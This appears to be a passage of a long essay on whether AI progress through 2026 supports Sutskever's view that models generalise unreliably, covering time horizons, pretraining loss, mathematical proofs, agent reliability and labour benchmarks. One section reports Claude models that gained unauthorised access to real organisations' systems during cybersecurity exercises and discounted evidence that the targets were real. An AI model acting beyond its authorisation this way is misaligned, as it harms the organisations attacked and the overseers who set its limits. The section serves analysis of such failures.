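| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
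| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a 27-hour horizon for public models on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. In January, METR had estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months for models released since 2023 and 2.9 months for those released since 2024. The latest figure lies between the two, so horizons have kept growing at roughly the pace of 2024 and 2025.

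This is evidence against a slowdown that some people expected. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted early in 2026 that growth would slow from tenfold a year in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizeable share of computing power. While RL is a small part of the budget, a company can multiply it many times over without spending much more in total. A tenfold increase in RL adds only 18% to total computing power if RL starts at 2% of it, but makes the total 5.5 times as large if RL starts at half. The slowdown had not appeared in METR's figures by November, though the period covered by the prediction has another year to run.

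### How far to trust the horizons

The table and the latest figure seem to show a marked slowdown, but the measurements are too uncertain to confirm it. The horizon rose from 12 hours in February to 27 in November, little more than one doubling in nine months. The interval for February's model, Opus 4.6, was so wide that its true horizon could easily have been 6 hours, in which case the horizon has doubled about every four months since. METR also changed its tasks in between. Cotra's forecasts illustrate this uncertainty. In January, before joining METR, she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. In March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she called that forecast much too conservative, yet the November figure was close to it.

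METR is running out of sufficiently hard tasks that it has timed people doing. In January, it had human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. If the horizon keeps growing tenfold a year, it will reach 270 hours by November 2027, which is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Paying three people $100 an hour to attempt each of 20 tasks of that length would cost about $1.6 million, and some attempts would fail.

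Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people need not distort the trend. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in those estimates through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide them by 2.3. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. The trend would be wrong only if the error grew with task length. This could happen if METR used more skilled people for harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

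Most of these tasks also have answers that a computer can check. METR's November update added some tasks that require judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. Models designed new tests of AI for METR, but its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but the results show that a 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks gives little idea of what a model can do with 27 hours' worth of less well-defined work.

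Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time horizons from tests greatly overstate what models do inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, his estimates from test scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. However, he derived those estimates from a general index of ability, so he did not compare METR's own measurements with the companies' data.

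### Whether pretraining had run out

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, which let outsiders check the reports of a plateau. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses on the company's test set of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

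Most of the improvement after GPT-4 came in 2026. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that the large gains began with GPT-5.3, although GPT-4.5 had done better than the models released around it because it was larger. The reports of late 2024 were therefore broadly right about OpenAI's pretraining for more than a year. RL produced large gains in the meantime, so those who took the reports to mean that AI as a whole had stopped improving were wrong.

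Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as before. The figure depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll gives METR's range as roughly four to ten. A smaller multiple would still contradict the idea that pretraining could produce no further gains.

Anthropic's figures, which Kaplan published on 4 December, suggest that the flat years were specific to OpenAI. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was flat. The two companies use different test data, so no one can compare their loss levels. But if the industry had run short of useful text in 2024, Anthropic's loss should have levelled off too.

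This fits gw's suggestion that OpenAI was catching up after failed attempts to scale. gw points out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, the steep fall in loss should end when OpenAI has used up its backlog of research, and the loss would then fall at closer to Anthropic's pace.

The flat stretch could also be partly an artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change in how GPT-4o and later models cut text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so the average error per token rises even if the model is no worse at predicting the text as a whole. If the new tokens were 10% longer on average, a model as good as GPT-4 would score 1.00 instead of 0.91. A model that scored 0.91 with the new tokens would therefore be better than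 GPT-4, but the chart would show no improvement.

Another doubt is that OpenAI measures the loss on its own code, and recent models train more heavily on code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tested this on 19 open reasoning models, after correcting for differences in tokens. It made little difference whether he measured the loss on code, web text or a mixture of other data, although OpenAI's models may behave differently.

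Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. At the pace since February, getting there from 0.76 would take about five or six months. His expectation isn't based on a formula. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The chart can show that pretraining is improving again, but not what the next improvement will make possible.

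### What the loss leaves out

Pachocki proposed the loss as a common measure for companies that want to slow down together. Kaplan objected that it misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limits on it would push companies towards more RL.

Ivanov's study estimates how much of models' progress is not reflected in their loss. He used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one scale, and fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's score from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. About half of the best open models' progress therefore seems to have come from something other than better prediction, such as RL or longer reasoning. This estimate is quite uncertain because it is based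 on only 19 models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%.

The ECI also shows no break in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss, and neither does METR's own index. The ECI's earlier breaks coincide with the spread of reasoning models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist observed that the best scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, and that OpenAI accounted for nearly all of this change. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. Each company seems to have sped up once and then improved at a steady rate. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale RL caused both changes and that Anthropic adopted it later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead attributes most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI's help with research.

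If nostalgebraist is right, a large part of recent progress came from adding one new stage of training. That would lend some support to Sutskever's belief that new ideas matter more than repeating the same recipe, and it would mean that the current pace could drop once companies have taken the main gains from RL. A steady rise in the ECI also does not show that abilities are growing steadily. Test scores rank models but have no natural unit, so a ten-point gain at one level may matter far more than the same gain at another.

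### Proofs in mathematics

Progress is easiest to see in mathematics, where the standard is a correct proof. In a September essay, *A beginning for mathematics*, the mathematician Litt (2026) recalled that three years earlier AI systems could not reliably add two numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. When the essay appeared, they were settling major open questions by themselves, and within three months they had settled several of the most famous ones.

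In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems, Retraction Watch reported. Mowshowitz reported that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore made at least some progress on about 9% of them, which would be an exceptional record for a human mathematician, but failed on the rest.

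At about the same time, an OpenAI model settled the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, according to *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). The problem asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions, and it is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. On 4 December OpenAI published a disproof by one of its models of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which said that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously must also match it smoothly.

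Between these two results, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, who worked with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Volunteers first checked that the code proved the right statement, because a slightly wrong definition can turn a hard theorem into an easy one. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem exactly matched an expert-vetted version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. Several separately written programs then checked the proof itself.

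A model could not have written 17 million correct lines without the Lean checker, and no person could have read that many in a day. If the model had left an average of one uncorrected error per million lines, the chance of all 17 million being correct would have been about one in 24 million. The checker rejects a faulty step immediately, so the model can try again until the step is right. This stops errors from compounding in the way LeCun describes, and a model that often makes mistakes can still produce a perfect result. Most jobs have no check that rejects bad decisions so quickly.

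The proof also still lacked a complete explanation for human readers five days after its release, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026). Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, as Mowshowitz reports, which should make an explanation easier to write. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) described a feeling among mathematicians that proofs had always been a proxy for their real aim, human understanding. He proposed giving academic credit for explanations that show why an idea is natural, much as mathematicians have done for new proofs.

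In an essay that Patel quotes, Toby Ord accepted that AI was starting to automate proof but saw "very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions" or find new fields of mathematics. A computer can check whether a model has proved a given statement. The value of a new question may become clear only after other people have worked on it for decades, so developers have no quick score for training a model to ask good ones. Patel replied that the same facts can be read the opposite way, because AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without needing the ability to ask such questions.

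These results count against Sutskever's comparison of models to the over-practised contest student. Models went from school contests to unsolved research problems in about a year, which memorised contest technique alone could not achieve. This is wide transfer within mathematics, but it does not show that a model trained this way would do well at work that nobody can check. Ord's examples suggest that such work may lag even within mathematics.

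### Chips, power, data and money

Progress could also slow for reasons unrelated to generalisation. In August 2024 Epoch AI estimated how large a single training run could be by 2030, given four physical limits. Electricity was the tightest limit and would allow about 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4. The supply of advanced chips would allow about 50,000 times, and data somewhat more. The loosest limit was latency, the time signals need to pass through a network's layers and between chips, which sets a minimum duration for each training step.

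The compute used in training runs was growing about fourfold a year. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, and at that rate a training run would use 10,000 times as much compute six to seven years later, so electrical power would begin to limit growth around 2029. Epoch also found, in a second report in September 2025, that scaling could probably continue until 2030. By then the largest cluster of AI chips would cost more than $100 billion. If that cost kept doubling every year, it would pass $3 trillion in 2035, or roughly a tenth of the annual output of the United States in 2025. Spending would almost certainly have to grow more slowly well before then.

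Sutskever's range begins in late 2030, just as these estimates end. If companies have not built his learner by about then, they will no longer be able to increase computing power as quickly, and progress will depend much more on better methods. His view that research has to replace scaling may therefore be more accurate for the 2030s than it was for 2026.

Epoch researchers estimated in 2024 that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, and that developers would have used all of it by some point between 2026 and 2032. Inkling's 45 trillion tokens, which include images and sound, are equivalent to 15% of that. Developers can also get more from the text they already have. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of public text collections and public model recipes, using one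 of each from every year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient.

Those gains came mostly from wider collection and better filtering, so a shortage of new text does not immediately stop progress. But filtering can't improve forever, because eventually there is little bad text left to remove. The experiment was also tiny by commercial standards, with each model using at most about one two-millionth of GPT-4's computing power. The tests were fairly easy and mostly multiple-choice. Nobody outside the AI companies knows whether data matters as much at the largest scale.

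### A failed prediction or an age of research

The simplest reading of the measurements to 2026 is that the prediction of a stall was wrong. Developers still use pretraining followed by RL, as they did when Sutskever gave his interview, yet the models' horizons have kept growing tenfold a year and OpenAI's loss has fallen faster than before. Patel had spoken of "a couple more years" of the current approach, so a stall by about late 2027 would still fit the prediction.

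On a more favourable reading, Sutskever was right to announce an age of research, and the research arrived. If OpenAI's loss fell because two years of new ideas came together in one model, then the improvement in pretraining did not come from scale alone. But this reading can explain any success, because every new model contains some new ideas that a defender can credit, and scaling has never meant building exactly the same model at a larger size. Sutskever also predicted that the missing idea would produce a system that learns like a person. Better data and better-run training would not count as that idea merely because researchers came up with them.

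OpenAI could do much to settle the question by training a model with its 2025 recipe and its 2026 computing power. If that model came close to the loss of GPT-6.2 Astra, scale would account for most of the gain, and Sutskever would have been wrong about what more scale could do. If it did little better than GPT-5.2, new methods would account for most of the gain. OpenAI would then also have to say what those methods were, because a better filter for web text is a very different discovery from a new way to learn.

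Even a clear result would concern only the causes of progress, while Sutskever's hedged claim was that progress would continue with something important still missing. Better evidence on whether something is missing would come from work that nobody can score automatically. METR could again ask models to design new tests of AI, and repeat this with each generation. If its staff start to use the designs, skill at checkable tasks is carrying over to judgement. If horizons grow another tenfold by late 2027 and the designs are still useless, Sutskever's diagnosis will look much stronger than it does from the trend lines alone.

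## How reliably AI agents do real work

Sutskever's argument began with the puzzle that in November 2025 models did very well on hard tests, but their economic effects lagged far behind. The gap has since narrowed but not closed. Agents complete several times as much paid freelance work as they did in 2025, but still much less than their scores on checkable tasks suggest. Their reliability has also improved more slowly than their average success rate.

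### Average success and reliability

Most tests report average success, the share of tasks that an agent completes when it tries each one once. A company that gives an agent the same kind of job every day also needs to know how often it will fail at a job it has done before. In 2024 Shunyu Yao and colleagues proposed a measure of this called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. If the agent succeeds with probability p each time and the attempts are independent:

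pass^k = p^k

An agent with a 90% success rate therefore has a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. To have a 90% chance of doing so, it would need a success rate of 98.7%. Pass@k, the measure used in the RL experiments, requires only one success in k attempts, so the same agent would score almost 100% with eight attempts.

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers of a shop or an airline. GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, completed fewer than half of the tasks on average. On the shop tasks, its pass^8, the chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts, was below 25%.

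The formula is too pessimistic when failures cluster in particular tasks. An agent that always completes the same nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is 90% instead of 43%. The figures Zhao cites on repeated attempts show that METR's tasks are closer to this case.

Researchers also measure sensitivity to rewording by phrasing the same request in several ways and dividing the success rate on the new versions by the rate on the original. If an agent completes 80% of requests as first written and 68% after rewording, the ratio is 0.85. A clerk who can handle "cancel my subscription" can also handle "end my plan", so an agent with a low ratio clearly shows the unreliable generalisation that Sutskever described.

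How much time an unreliable agent saves depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a task takes a person an hour and an agent gets it right 90% of the time. If checking takes 10 minutes and the person redoes the failures, the average task takes 16 minutes of human time. If checking takes 50 minutes, the average rises to 56 minutes, and the agent saves only four. An agent can therefore score 90% on a test and have little economic value.

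### Whether reliability keeps up with accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues found in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that reliability improved much less than accuracy over about two years of new models. They tested 15 models released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 26 airline requests from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA. The GAIA tasks require an agent to search the web, work with files and combine what it finds. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail a fifth of the time, changed the format of the data and asked each agent how confident it was in its work.

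Reliability rose moderately on the airline requests and hardly at all on GAIA. Every model often succeeded at a task on one attempt and failed on another. Agents usually chose similar kinds of action each time but took them in a different order. They coped well when a tool broke down, but rewording a request could still make them fail. The latest models handled rewording somewhat better. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a problem.

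Recent models have become better at estimating their overall success rate, but this doesn't by itself show users which results to check. An agent could report 90% confidence in every task and succeed at 90% of them without indicating which ones are likely to fail. Telling likely successes from likely failures is a separate skill, which improved on the airline requests but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse at it than older ones.

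Part of the lag comes from how the study measures consistency. For a task on which an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts, the score is:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

The consistency score for a task is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails. If an agent that used to fail every time now succeeds on three attempts out of five, its score drops from 1 to 0.04, although it has become more useful. Progress on hard tasks can therefore lower consistency for a while. The effect on the overall reliability score is smaller, because that score averages consistency with several other measures.

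Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that a capable enough model is automatically reliable, since a model that never fails is perfectly consistent. They answer that current models are far from that point on realistic tasks. Both sides can be right if agents become reliable at one kind of job at a time. An agent may become reliable at simple refunds but remain erratic on harder requests, and a test of only hard requests would show no improvement.

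The study's most recent models were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so it doesn't cover the models that mastered ARC-AGI-3 that autumn. It also used only 26 airline tasks, so a single task changes the average by almost four percentage points. The researchers had discarded the other 24 because they contained errors, such as wrong answer keys, which can make a reliable agent look unreliable. They also tried only one way of organising each agent's work, although OpenAI's experience with ARC-AGI-3 showed that this can greatly affect results.

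### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether an agent can complete a freelance job that someone has already paid a person to do. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, data analysis and video games. Together they represent more than 6,000 hours of work. Human evaluators compare the agent's finished product with the professional's. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work at least as good.

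When the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI launched the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or 6 of 240 projects. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reports a best score of 16.1% by July 2026. The Decoder attributes that score to Claude Fable 5 and gives 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best score doubled about every three months, similar to the growth in METR's horizons, though a percentage can't keep doubling for long. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out after these results.

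Claude Opus 4.6 shows how large the gap between tests and paid work can be. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. If its success rate falls with task length as steeply as METR's curve for an earlier Claude model, it should succeed on about 32% of tasks that take 25 hours, the average for projects in the index. Opus 4.6 completed 4.17% of the projects. Many of them take less than the average time, so if its software skill had carried over fully, it should have completed more than 32%.

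Poor transfer is only one possible reason. METR's tasks are mostly software, while many of the freelance projects require judging how something looks or sounds, and developers may have trained models much less on such work. The standards also differ, since a program passes METR's checks if it works, but an evaluator can reject a working design because it looks amateurish. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the standard as work that a paying client would accept.

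### Tasks from 44 occupations

Results on OpenAI's GDPval are much more favourable. The benchmark, released in September 2025, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. A task might be to write a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compare the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. That December OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

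In the same autumn, the best models performed at about the level of experts on one index and failed 97% of projects on another. The tests differ mainly in how much of the job they include. A GDPval task comes with its files and precise instructions, and the result is usually a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. A freelance project may require dozens of decisions and files that all have to fit together.

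Even the Remote Labor Index leaves out much of a real job. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) concludes that progress on both tests should go along with real usefulness, but that high scores would not mean AI could automate whole digital professions. The tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. Neither test includes the time an architect spends finding out what a client wants or dealing with the consequences of last month's decisions. They also don't measure what an agent learns over six months in one job, which is what Sutskever's definition depends on.

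### Experienced developers with and without AI

A randomised trial can measure usefulness more directly, because it includes the time people spend writing instructions, waiting and correcting mistakes. METR ran one between February and June 2025, and Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes its design. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they had known for five years on average. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

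The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved about 20%. Surveys in which workers estimate how much AI helps them may be wrong in the same way.

The result fits Sutskever's description of a model that passes hard coding tests and then wastes its user's time. But these developers knew their code extremely well, so they had less to gain from help than a newcomer. The estimate was also very uncertain, and the slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. The developers also chose which tasks to submit, and one of them admits in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* to holding back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI, along with large open-ended ones that were hard to describe.

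This kind of selection can hide a real benefit. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for three of them but doesn't change the rest. AI then saves 15% of the total time. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the measured saving will be zero.

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with more developers and newer tools, but the same problem largely ruined it. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) calls the results an unreliable signal of how much AI helped. Bowley (2026) explains in *METR's developer productivity research* that some developers now depended so heavily on AI that they refused to work without it. In the raw figures, returning developers finished 18% faster with AI and new recruits 4% faster, but both uncertainty ranges included no effect. Bowley warns against the posts that presented the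 18% as a finding.

METR thought AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence for the size of this increase" (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*). The refusals are also limited evidence that the tools had become more useful, since developers in the first trial liked AI even while it slowed them down. Models have improved greatly since both trials, so neither result is a good measure of what agents can do at the end of 2026.

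### Agents that misjudged a real situation

Averages are a poor guide to rare and serious failures. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. They saw much evidence that the systems were real but mostly discounted it.

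Such behaviour could be a failure of generalisation. A model trained only on simulated targets may treat a real one as simulated too, much as the hospital model in the earlier example relied on a mark from the old scanner. It could also be a failure of goals, if the model prioritises completing the exercise over avoiding harm. Or it could be a failure of judgement, if the model recognises that the target is real and aims to avoid harm, but doesn't check whether it has permission.

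Anthropic reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence, which helps to separate these explanations. If a model had failed to recognise that a system was real, clearer signs should have stopped it. Given clearer signs, Claude Mythos 5 mentioned more often that it might do real harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of it, shown the same evidence without the preceding work, were much more likely to recognise a real system. The model therefore had the necessary knowledge, but its commitment to the task seems to have distorted how it used it. This looks more like a fault in its goals than a lack of understanding.

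By contrast, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it, and almost never questioned that assumption. When Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so its main failure was poor judgement. A third model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a copy, and stopped when it discovered the mistake, although in most reruns it carried on.

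Anthropic found no single cause in training. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it had suggested that flawed training tasks probably contributed. It also described a model that learned to write notes to a reviewer in some tasks and then wrote them in tasks that had no reviewer, a small example of a habit generalising too far.

These case reports can't show how often such failures happen. The four incidents involved only seven runs, all in exercises built by the same outside company, and the models ran without their usual safeguards. The instructions were also false, and no one has tested how many people would have made the same mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs of a separate UK AI Security Institute test, where the internet connection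 was deliberate. That rate applies to only one model in one exercise.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models always stated first, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so they could behave better or worse in a real case.

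### Whether learning values is also generalisation

Sutskever thinks giving models good goals and getting them to generalise reliably may be the same problem. In the conversation with Patel, he said that a model's abilities to learn human values and to act on them are both fragile, and asked, "are these not all instances of unreliable generalization?" Developers can show a model only a limited number of examples of good conduct. The model has to work out from them how to behave in situations nobody foresaw, just as it must when it learns to program. If Sutskever is right, a better principle of learning would make models more capable and safer.

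Mythos 5's behaviour gives his suggestion some support. The model's good conduct in familiar tests did not carry over to a kind of cybersecurity exercise that Anthropic had never tested, which had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real or simulated. Anthropic also found that more varied alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test that the training did not include, as one would expect if the problem were one of generalisation.

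But strong generalisation can also spread bad behaviour. The GPT-4o model trained on insecure code generalised the bad intent in its examples to unrelated conversations. A model that generalised better might have done so even more consistently. Good behaviour therefore depends heavily on whether the examples and scores used in training represent what people want, and a new learning principle would not correct those that don't. People can also fully understand that something is wrong and do it anyway. Sutskever put his suggestion as a series of questions, which he said could not yet be answered.

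### Slow change in organisations

The gap between test scores and economic effects could have a cause outside the models. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that slow change in people and organisations limits its effects more than the models do. For instance, AI might speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. On this view, even a perfectly reliable learner would take a long time to transform the economy, and slow growth would not be evidence against current methods.

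Unreliability can itself slow adoption. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) describes a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's own tests but missed about two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. A hospital that now insists on lengthy trials is responding sensibly to a failure of generalisation, though it may look slow to change. Kapoor and Narayanan also worked on the study of agent reliability, and with Bommasani they see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Their position is therefore compatible with much of Sutskever's diagnosis.

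Generative AI reached close to 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The report estimates the benefit to American consumers, beyond what they pay, at $172 billion a year, or about 0.6% of the country's economic output. But people can ask a chatbot for a recipe without any change in how a company works, while letting an agent approve insurance claims may require new rules, new software and someone to take responsibility for mistakes.

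Some evidence suggests larger effects on work. Companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the employment firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, reported in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. These figures depend on the reasons companies choose to give. A company that hired too many people may prefer to blame AI, and the figures don't count jobs that companies automate by leaving vacancies unfilled.

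The Remote Labor Index is the best existing way to tell whether AI has replaced few freelancers because the models are limited or because organisations are slow to adopt them. An agent receives a project and submits a finished product, which an evaluator compares with a person's, so no organisation has to change for the agent to do well. In July 2026, the best agent failed on 84% of the projects. At least until then, the models' limits were enough to explain why so few freelancers had been replaced. If scores rise to 80% and freelancers' earnings hardly change, slow adoption will become the better explanation.

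### Data that could separate the explanations

Companies could better tell where their savings come from by keeping the model fixed. If an insurer used the same model for two years and the savings kept growing, the growth would have to come from better procedures and more experienced staff. If savings stayed flat until a new model arrived and then jumped within weeks, the old model had been limiting them. Few companies would willingly keep an outdated model for that long, but some regulated ones may have to because approving a new one takes time.

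Another approach is to compare new companies with established ones, since a firm founded in 2026 can organise itself around agents from the start, with no old software or job descriptions to replace. If new firms need far fewer people to do the same work, the technology is ready and older firms are slow to adopt it. If they end up about the same size because they have to hire people to check the agents, reliability is the more likely constraint. The comparison would need to include new firms that failed, since those that trusted unreliable agents may no longer exist.

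The most useful records would show how often people correct an agent's work and how long they spend checking it. Employers would need to separate routine cases from unfamiliar ones and record the same figures for human staff. If agents made no more mistakes than employees on unfamiliar cases but managers still reviewed all the agents' work, the obstacle would be organisational. If mistakes fell on routine cases but stayed high on unfamiliar ones, Sutskever's diagnosis would fit better.

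METR could also adapt its trial to developers who refuse to work without AI by giving randomly chosen teams a new model three months before the others and comparing how much finished software each team produced. It would need to follow that software for perhaps a year, because code that an agent writes quickly may be expensive to maintain. This would measure how much a better model helps people who already use AI, which is closer to the present question than whether they would be faster without it.

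## Whether AI can automate AI research before it generalises reliably

An agent that fails most freelance projects could still excel at AI research, which may be the job that matters most. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, describes a potential feedback loop in which more capable AI does more of the research that produces more capable AI. If the loop is strong enough, superintelligence could arrive well before Sutskever's range begins in late 2030.

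People call this loop recursive self-improvement, but they define the term very differently. AISI reserves it for full automation, when AI needs no human help. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies it even when people still do almost all the work or the gains soon fade. Under the wider definition, a company could announce recursive self-improvement as soon as its programmers started using good coding agents.

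### Patel's change of mind

Earlier in 2026 Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He had argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness. He still thinks so. In Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. He changed his mind about whether AI needs those missing abilities before it can automate AI research. His essay of 13 November argues roughly as follows:

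1. Models are already extremely good at well-defined problems with checkable answers, as their results in mathematics show.
2. AI research consists largely of such problems.
3. Models will therefore match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.
4. These automated researchers will fit as much progress into one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6.
5. Their discoveries will improve AI in general, because a better learning method usually helps with many kinds of task.
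6. By 2030, AI will therefore be at least as good as the best human experts in every field.

If Patel is right, current methods would produce an automated researcher that finds a better one. Sutskever could then be correct that current methods will never produce a human-like learner, but still be wrong about the date.

The argument depends most on the claim that AI research results can be checked. Patel contrasts this research with mathematics, where people value new concepts more than settling many conjectures. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a new recipe trains a better model, and it can test that without a theory of why the recipe works. Patel gives the example of the transformer. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, because many researchers had already seen the advantages of attention, its central mechanism. Today's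 models are good at combining known ideas in this way and can work without breaks.

The example looks easier in hindsight than it was. A researcher who knows 100 components and wants to combine three of them has 161,700 possible combinations. Testing them all would cost about $160 million at $1,000 per test, which a large company could afford, but about $16 billion at $100,000 per test. A model without good judgement could search the whole list only if small, cheap experiments reliably showed which ideas work.

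Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objected that researchers must define a measure before they can improve a model's score on it. She thinks most of the work of making AGI is turning a vague aim into a measure that a model can't game. Patel replied that the pretraining loss is already such a measure, and that other measures would work for any method. He suggested measuring how quickly a system masters a video game that is new to it, or testing whether a model trained on nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity.

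ARC-AGI-3 is similar to Patel's video-game test, and its history supports both of them. Developers raised the best score to 100% within months, but the top-scoring model still often misreads what its users want. If a company told a thousand automated researchers to raise that score, they might succeed without finding a better way to learn.

Wu also doubted that AI could supply the data that progress requires. Patel answered that pretraining data have improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. That answer is weaker for RL, because someone who builds practice tasks in tax law has to know what good tax advice looks like.

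### How fast the loop could run

A simple model shows why some people expect an explosion and others a gradual slowdown. Let r be the number of times AI capability doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. "Capability" here usually means software efficiency, so a doubling halves the computing power needed for a given result. Suppose AI does all the research, and its effort at any moment is proportional to its capability.

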